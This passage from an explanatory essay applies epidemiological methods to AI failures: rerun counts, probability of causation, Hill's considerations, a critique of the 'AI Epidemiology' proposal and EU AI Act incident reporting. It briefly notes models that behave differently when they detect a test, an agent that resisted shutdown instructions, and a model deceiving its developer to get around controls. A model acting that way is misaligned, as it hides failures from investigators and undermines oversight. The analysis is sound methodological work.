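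## What carries over to AI failures and what does not

An investigator can test a model's explanation of its own failure by rerunning the model with one condition changed and everything else the same. Doctors and accident investigators can seldom do that, so they developed many other methods. The table compares what each method would need from an AI system.

| Method | What it needs | Whether AI systems supply it | Claim it can support |
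|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing failures with ordinary runs, as in the smoking studies | Records of both | Only if someone logged the ordinary runs | The condition raises the failure rate, if confounding is unlikely |
| Counting a few striking cases, as with DES | A rare, distinctive failure and the number of runs | Seldom, because the background rate is usually unknown | The condition raises the failure rate |
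| Comparing a system with itself over time, as in the vaccine studies | Dates of exposures and failures, and a stable system | Partly, because developers update models | The condition raises the failure rate |
| Judging one report, as with Ruth's hives | Timing, other possible causes, and the effect of removing the condition | Often, if the log is complete | The condition possibly or probably produced this failure |
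| Rechallenge and N-of-1 trials, as with statins | A condition that investigators can switch on and off | Yes, if someone saved the model and the starting point | The condition raises the failure rate, and removing it lowers the rate |
| Bounds on the probability of causation, as in the Bendectin cases | Two failure rates without confounding | Yes, from reruns | The condition probably produced this failure |
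| Performance-shaping factors, as at Three Mile Island | A list of conditions and a measurement of each one's effect | Yes, by experiment | The condition raises the failure rate |
| Retraining without a suspected reward or dataset | The training data, the code and a lot of computing power | Only for the developer | The training choice raises the failure rate |
| Asking the model | The transcript and the same model | Yes, cheaply | None by itself, but the answer may suggest a condition to test |

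None of these methods shows how a condition produces a failure inside the model.

Removing the cause of a failure does not always bring the failure rate back down. If a line in a system prompt causes failures, deleting it should lower the rate again, because an ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. But dropping a reward from training does not undo what the model learned from it, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

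### How many reruns it takes

An investigator can restart a saved model from the same state as often as the budget allows. Nothing carries over from one rerun to the next unless someone adds it to the input. Rechallenge is also much safer, because an agent whose tools are sealed off from real systems can delete a database repeatedly without harming anyone.

Rare failures still take many runs to observe. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, about 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even 3,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, so a product that handles a million tasks a day could still fail about a thousand times daily.

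Seeing a failure once doesn't show what causes it. For that, an investigator has to compare failure rates with and without a condition. A common standard allows a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of runs needed under each condition is then roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

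Here p₁ and p₀ are the failure rates with and without the condition, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. In the opening section's example, an agent deleted the wrong file in 12 per cent of runs with an added line in its system prompt and 3 per cent without it. For these rates, the formula gives about 130 runs with the line and 130 without it. The table shows how quickly the required number of runs grows when failures are rarer or the effect is smaller.

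| Failure rate with the condition | Failure rate without it | Runs needed under each |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 130 |
| 1.2% | 0.3% | 1,440 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 4,350 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

If each run cost $5, the first comparison would cost $1,300 and the last $53,000. That is cheap for a large developer but not for a small business whose agent has deleted a file.

### From failure rates to one failure

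If the agent's true failure rates are 12 per cent with the added line and 3 per cent without it, the probability that the line caused a particular failure is between 75 and 100 per cent. But 130 runs under each condition give only rough estimates of these rates. Suppose the agent fails in 16 of 130 runs with the line and 4 of 130 without it. The relative risk is 4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 11.6. The lower bound on the probability of causation could therefore be from 27 to 91 per cent.

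The investigator could say that the line raises the failure rate, but not yet that it probably produced this failure. To say that, the whole confidence interval for the relative risk should be above 2. The investigator would need about 650 runs under each condition for an 80 per cent chance of getting such an interval, five times as many as it takes to detect that the line has an effect.

Reruns help with the reference-class problem. Courts had to decide which other mothers a plaintiff resembled, whereas an investigator can rerun the same agent on the same task with the same files. The investigator must still choose where in the transcript to start. Suppose the agent wrote a plan at step 40 to clear out old files, then deleted the wrong file at step 60. In reruns from step 50, when the plan is already written, it might delete that file 80 per cent of the time with or without the added line.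 The line would look harmless, although it may have contributed to the deletion by leading the agent to write the plan. To measure the line's whole effect, the investigator has to start before the agent has read it. Reruns from later steps can help show when failure became likely.

If the random numbers that the software used to pick each token were saved, an investigator could replay the original run exactly, but still could not settle what would have happened without the line. Removing the line changes the token probabilities, and there is more than one reasonable way to match the old random numbers to the new probabilities. These methods can give different answers for the same run, so the probability of causation usually remains a range.

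### Where AI systems are harder to study

Investigators often lack the records they need to recreate a failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how companies and regulators define, monitor and report AI failures, notes that a business using someone else's model may not be able to see everything the model received, and that evidence may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the maker of an application. Automated monitoring also misses many failures. In one analysis cited in the review, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. People are more likely to report a failure that is dramatic or easy to blame on AI, so their reports can be as unrepresentative as doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions.

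Model updates can invalidate comparisons between time periods. Suppose a hospital removes a line from its system prompt in the same week that its supplier updates the model. If failures then fall, either change could be responsible. Tempest-Walters points out that a doctor who uses an updated model gets no record of which answers have changed. An update can also alter any of the traits that must stay fixed in a self-controlled study. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging every such change, including changes to tools and safety filters. A log lets investigators separate the periods before and after an update, but they can rerun the old version only if the developer has kept it.

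Live tools also make reruns difficult, because an investigator can restore a copy of a database but not a customer's inbox or last month's internet. The investigator can play back the tools' recorded responses, but only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If removing a line leads the agent to make a new request, the recording has no response to it, and someone has to invent one. Reruns are therefore least realistic when removing the line changes what the agent does.

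A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose that in real use an agent deletes the wrong file in 12 per cent of runs with an added line and 3 per cent without it, but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects half the tests under both conditions, the reruns will give rates of 6 and 1.5 per cent, and the relative risk will still be 4. But suppose the added line makes the situation look artificial, so that the agent detects 75 per cent of the tests with the line and none without it. Both rates will then be 3 per cent, and the line will seem to have no effect. One check is to compare the failure rate in reruns under the original conditions with the rate in real use. A much lower rate in the reruns would be a warning that they differ from real use in a way that affects the failure.

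Finally, copies of a model do not make independent mistakes. Reruns from one saved state are independent if each uses fresh random draws and the copies cannot communicate, but they provide evidence about only that state. For example, an investigator might estimate a model's average failure rate over many tasks by running 13 tasks ten times each. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, the 130 runs provide about as much information as 35 independent ones (130 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3).

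Shared mistakes also make a second copy of a model a poor check on the first. If a checker misses a certain error once in 100 times, two independent checkers will both miss it once in 10,000 times. Two copies of the same model might both miss it nearly once in 100 times, because they fail on the same inputs.

### Which of Hill's considerations still help

*Experiment* is much more powerful for AI failures, because an investigator can assign conditions at random and repeat the test, whereas Hill had to wait for people to give up smoking. *Strength* matters less when conditions are randomly assigned, because random assignment already deals with confounding. It is still important when investigators have only logs, as with the 78-fold ratio for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

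*Temporality* still applies fully, and timestamps make it easier to check. An instruction added on Tuesday did not cause Monday's failure. *Specificity* also remains useful because negative controls are easy to run. An investigator can replace the suspected sentence with a harmless one of the same length. If failures are just as common, the suspected wording is probably not the cause.

*Consistency* is weaker evidence than it looks. A thousand runs of one model are more like one patient tested a thousand times than like a thousand patients. Results from different developers' models are better evidence, although those models learn from much of the same text. A failure to replicate on another model may also be weak evidence against a cause, since the same shutdown instruction worked almost perfectly on some models and poorly on Grok 4. Claims about causes should therefore name the model and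 version.

*Gradient* helps with causes that vary in amount, such as the number of training examples that mention goblins or the length of time an agent may reason. It helps less with wording, because changing one word can have a large effect while adding ten more can have none.

*Plausibility*, *coherence* and *analogy* carry over least well to AI failures, because they depend on background knowledge and researchers have little settled knowledge of how large models work. People tend to fill the gap with human psychology, which is why "the agent panicked" sounds like an explanation. An analogy with a similarly trained model is safer than one with a person.

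### The AI Epidemiology proposal

AI Epidemiology, Tempest-Walters's proposal to manage AI failures using patterns in outputs, depends on ratings of each answer's risk, accuracy and fit with guidelines. Software summarises a professional's question, the AI's answer and the reasons the AI gave. A second AI system produces the ratings by comparing the answer with professional guidelines. The software then records whether the professional followed the advice and, if not, what they did instead. These records and the eventual outcomes are supposed to correct the ratings over time.

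The feasibility study was tiny. In October 2025, one consultant ophthalmologist reviewed the system's analysis of three GPT-5 answers about eye patients. The doctor agreed with 17 of 18 entries, accepting all nine summaries and eight of the nine ratings. Even if the nine ratings were independent, eight agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 52 per cent.

The paper reports the agreement on ratings as an intraclass correlation of 0.89, but this is just eight divided by nine. A real intraclass correlation compares the differences between cases with the disagreements between raters. The system rated all three answers highly accurate and the doctor agreed each time, so the accuracy ratings did not vary. The correlation for accuracy is therefore undefined, although the paper gives it as 1.0.

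In the most informative case, GPT-5 recommended laser treatment for a patient at risk of glaucoma, and the doctor overrode it. The doctor would have offered the laser only after confirming that the patient belonged to a higher-risk group. This was the only answer the doctor overrode, but the system had rated it highly for both accuracy and fit with guidelines, as it had the two answers the doctor accepted, so the ratings did not distinguish it from them. Tempest-Walters treats this as a reason to recalibrate the ratings, and acknowledges that testing whether they predict anything would take at least 500 cases with known outcomes.

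Even if a larger study found that the ratings predict trouble, they would not identify its cause. AI Epidemiology compares its approach to Joseph Goldberger's work on pellagra, which he linked to poor diet in 1914, long before anyone identified the missing nutrient. But Goldberger also improved the diets in Mississippi orphanages, and the disease disappeared there. AI Epidemiology's approach records what professionals do anyway, so it has no comparable intervention.

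Outcomes can also mislead. In one of the paper's invented examples, an AI system recommends rejecting mortgage applicants who went bankrupt over medical bills but have paid reliably since. Advisers approve 68 per cent of them anyway, and only 2.8 per cent of those loans default, compared with 3.6 per cent of all the lender's mortgages. The software therefore classifies such recommendations as unreliable. But the advisers probably approved the safest applicants, and nobody knows how many of the other 32 per cent would have defaulted.

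The warnings could also reinforce themselves. If a doctor reads that experts rejected similar advice 71 per cent of the time, the doctor may reject it too, and the software will count that as further evidence. Tempest-Walters expects data on outcomes to correct such errors. That could work where outcomes are quick and clear, but the outcomes of many medical and legal decisions are slow and unclear.

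The proposal is better for finding suspicious patterns than for explaining them. If a hospital found that doctors often overrode advice about one kind of patient, it could rerun those cases with a changed prompt or different guidelines. The records would raise the suspicion, as the first reports about a drug do, and the reruns would test the suspected cause.

### When European law requires a report

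One reason for regulating AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that it is often impossible to find out why a system took a particular action. Accordingly, *Article 73* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider does not have to explain the failure first. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams and controlling critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

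The provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects the system caused it. The first report can be incomplete.

Article 73's "reasonable likelihood" standard is a test of single-case causation that concerns the link between the system and the harm. If a hospital's software wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies, the provider has to judge whether the ranking contributed to the death, but does not first have to explain why the software ranked the patient low. Article 73 does not specify a probability for "reasonable likelihood". It is presumably a lower standard than "more likely than not", because the provider can meet it without establishing a link. A one-in-three chance of a causal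 link would be too low to win a Bendectin-style lawsuit but could well be enough to require a report.

Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to repair a dangerous system quickly should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version first.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force that postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Provisions that were not postponed still apply from 2 August (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and lasts until 2 December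 2027 for uses such as hiring and education. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it seems to be in force. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so until they apply, it is unclear how many systems Article 73 covers.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* announced a draft the following month. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, according to its *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists examples of a malfunction from the draft, including misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour.

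Under a separate rule, developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the AI Office about its July 2026 incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

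### What incident reports leave out

Regulators do not agree on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition requires actual harm, while California's also covers some events that only increase a catastrophic risk, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Other high-risk industries have established systems for collecting near misses, but AI has no widely used one. This is a serious gap in the evidence about causes, because near misses are usually more common than disasters. For example, investigators of Three Mile Island could learn from nine earlier cases of stuck valves.

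It is also unclear how to count a failure that recurs. If one faulty update causes 1,000 failures, someone estimating a user's risk would count 1,000 events, but someone studying how often updates go wrong would count one.

Report forms cover causes in different ways. The Commission first asks open questions, such as what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework that lists categories such as human error and intentional misuse. Open questions can produce vague answers, but a list of categories may encourage people to choose a cause before they have evidence for it.

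Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which people first describe what the system did, without causal explanations, and only later give suspected causes. This separation is good because the description stays useful even if the first suspicion turns out to be wrong. People can also mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. But the form has no field for how often the system did the same work without failing, and nobody can calculate a background rate without that information. It also has no field for whether anyone has kept a copy of the system that investigators can rerun, which they would need to test a suspected cause on the original system.

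Continuous logging would supply some of this information, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend it. They also recommend keeping as little personal data as possible, and accept that the two aims conflict. Sampling could reduce the conflict. A comparison group only has to be representative, so Doll and Hill did not need to interview everyone in London without lung cancer. A service with ten million runs a month could keep every reported failure and a random sample of one in 1,000 other runs, which would leave about 10,000 for comparison.
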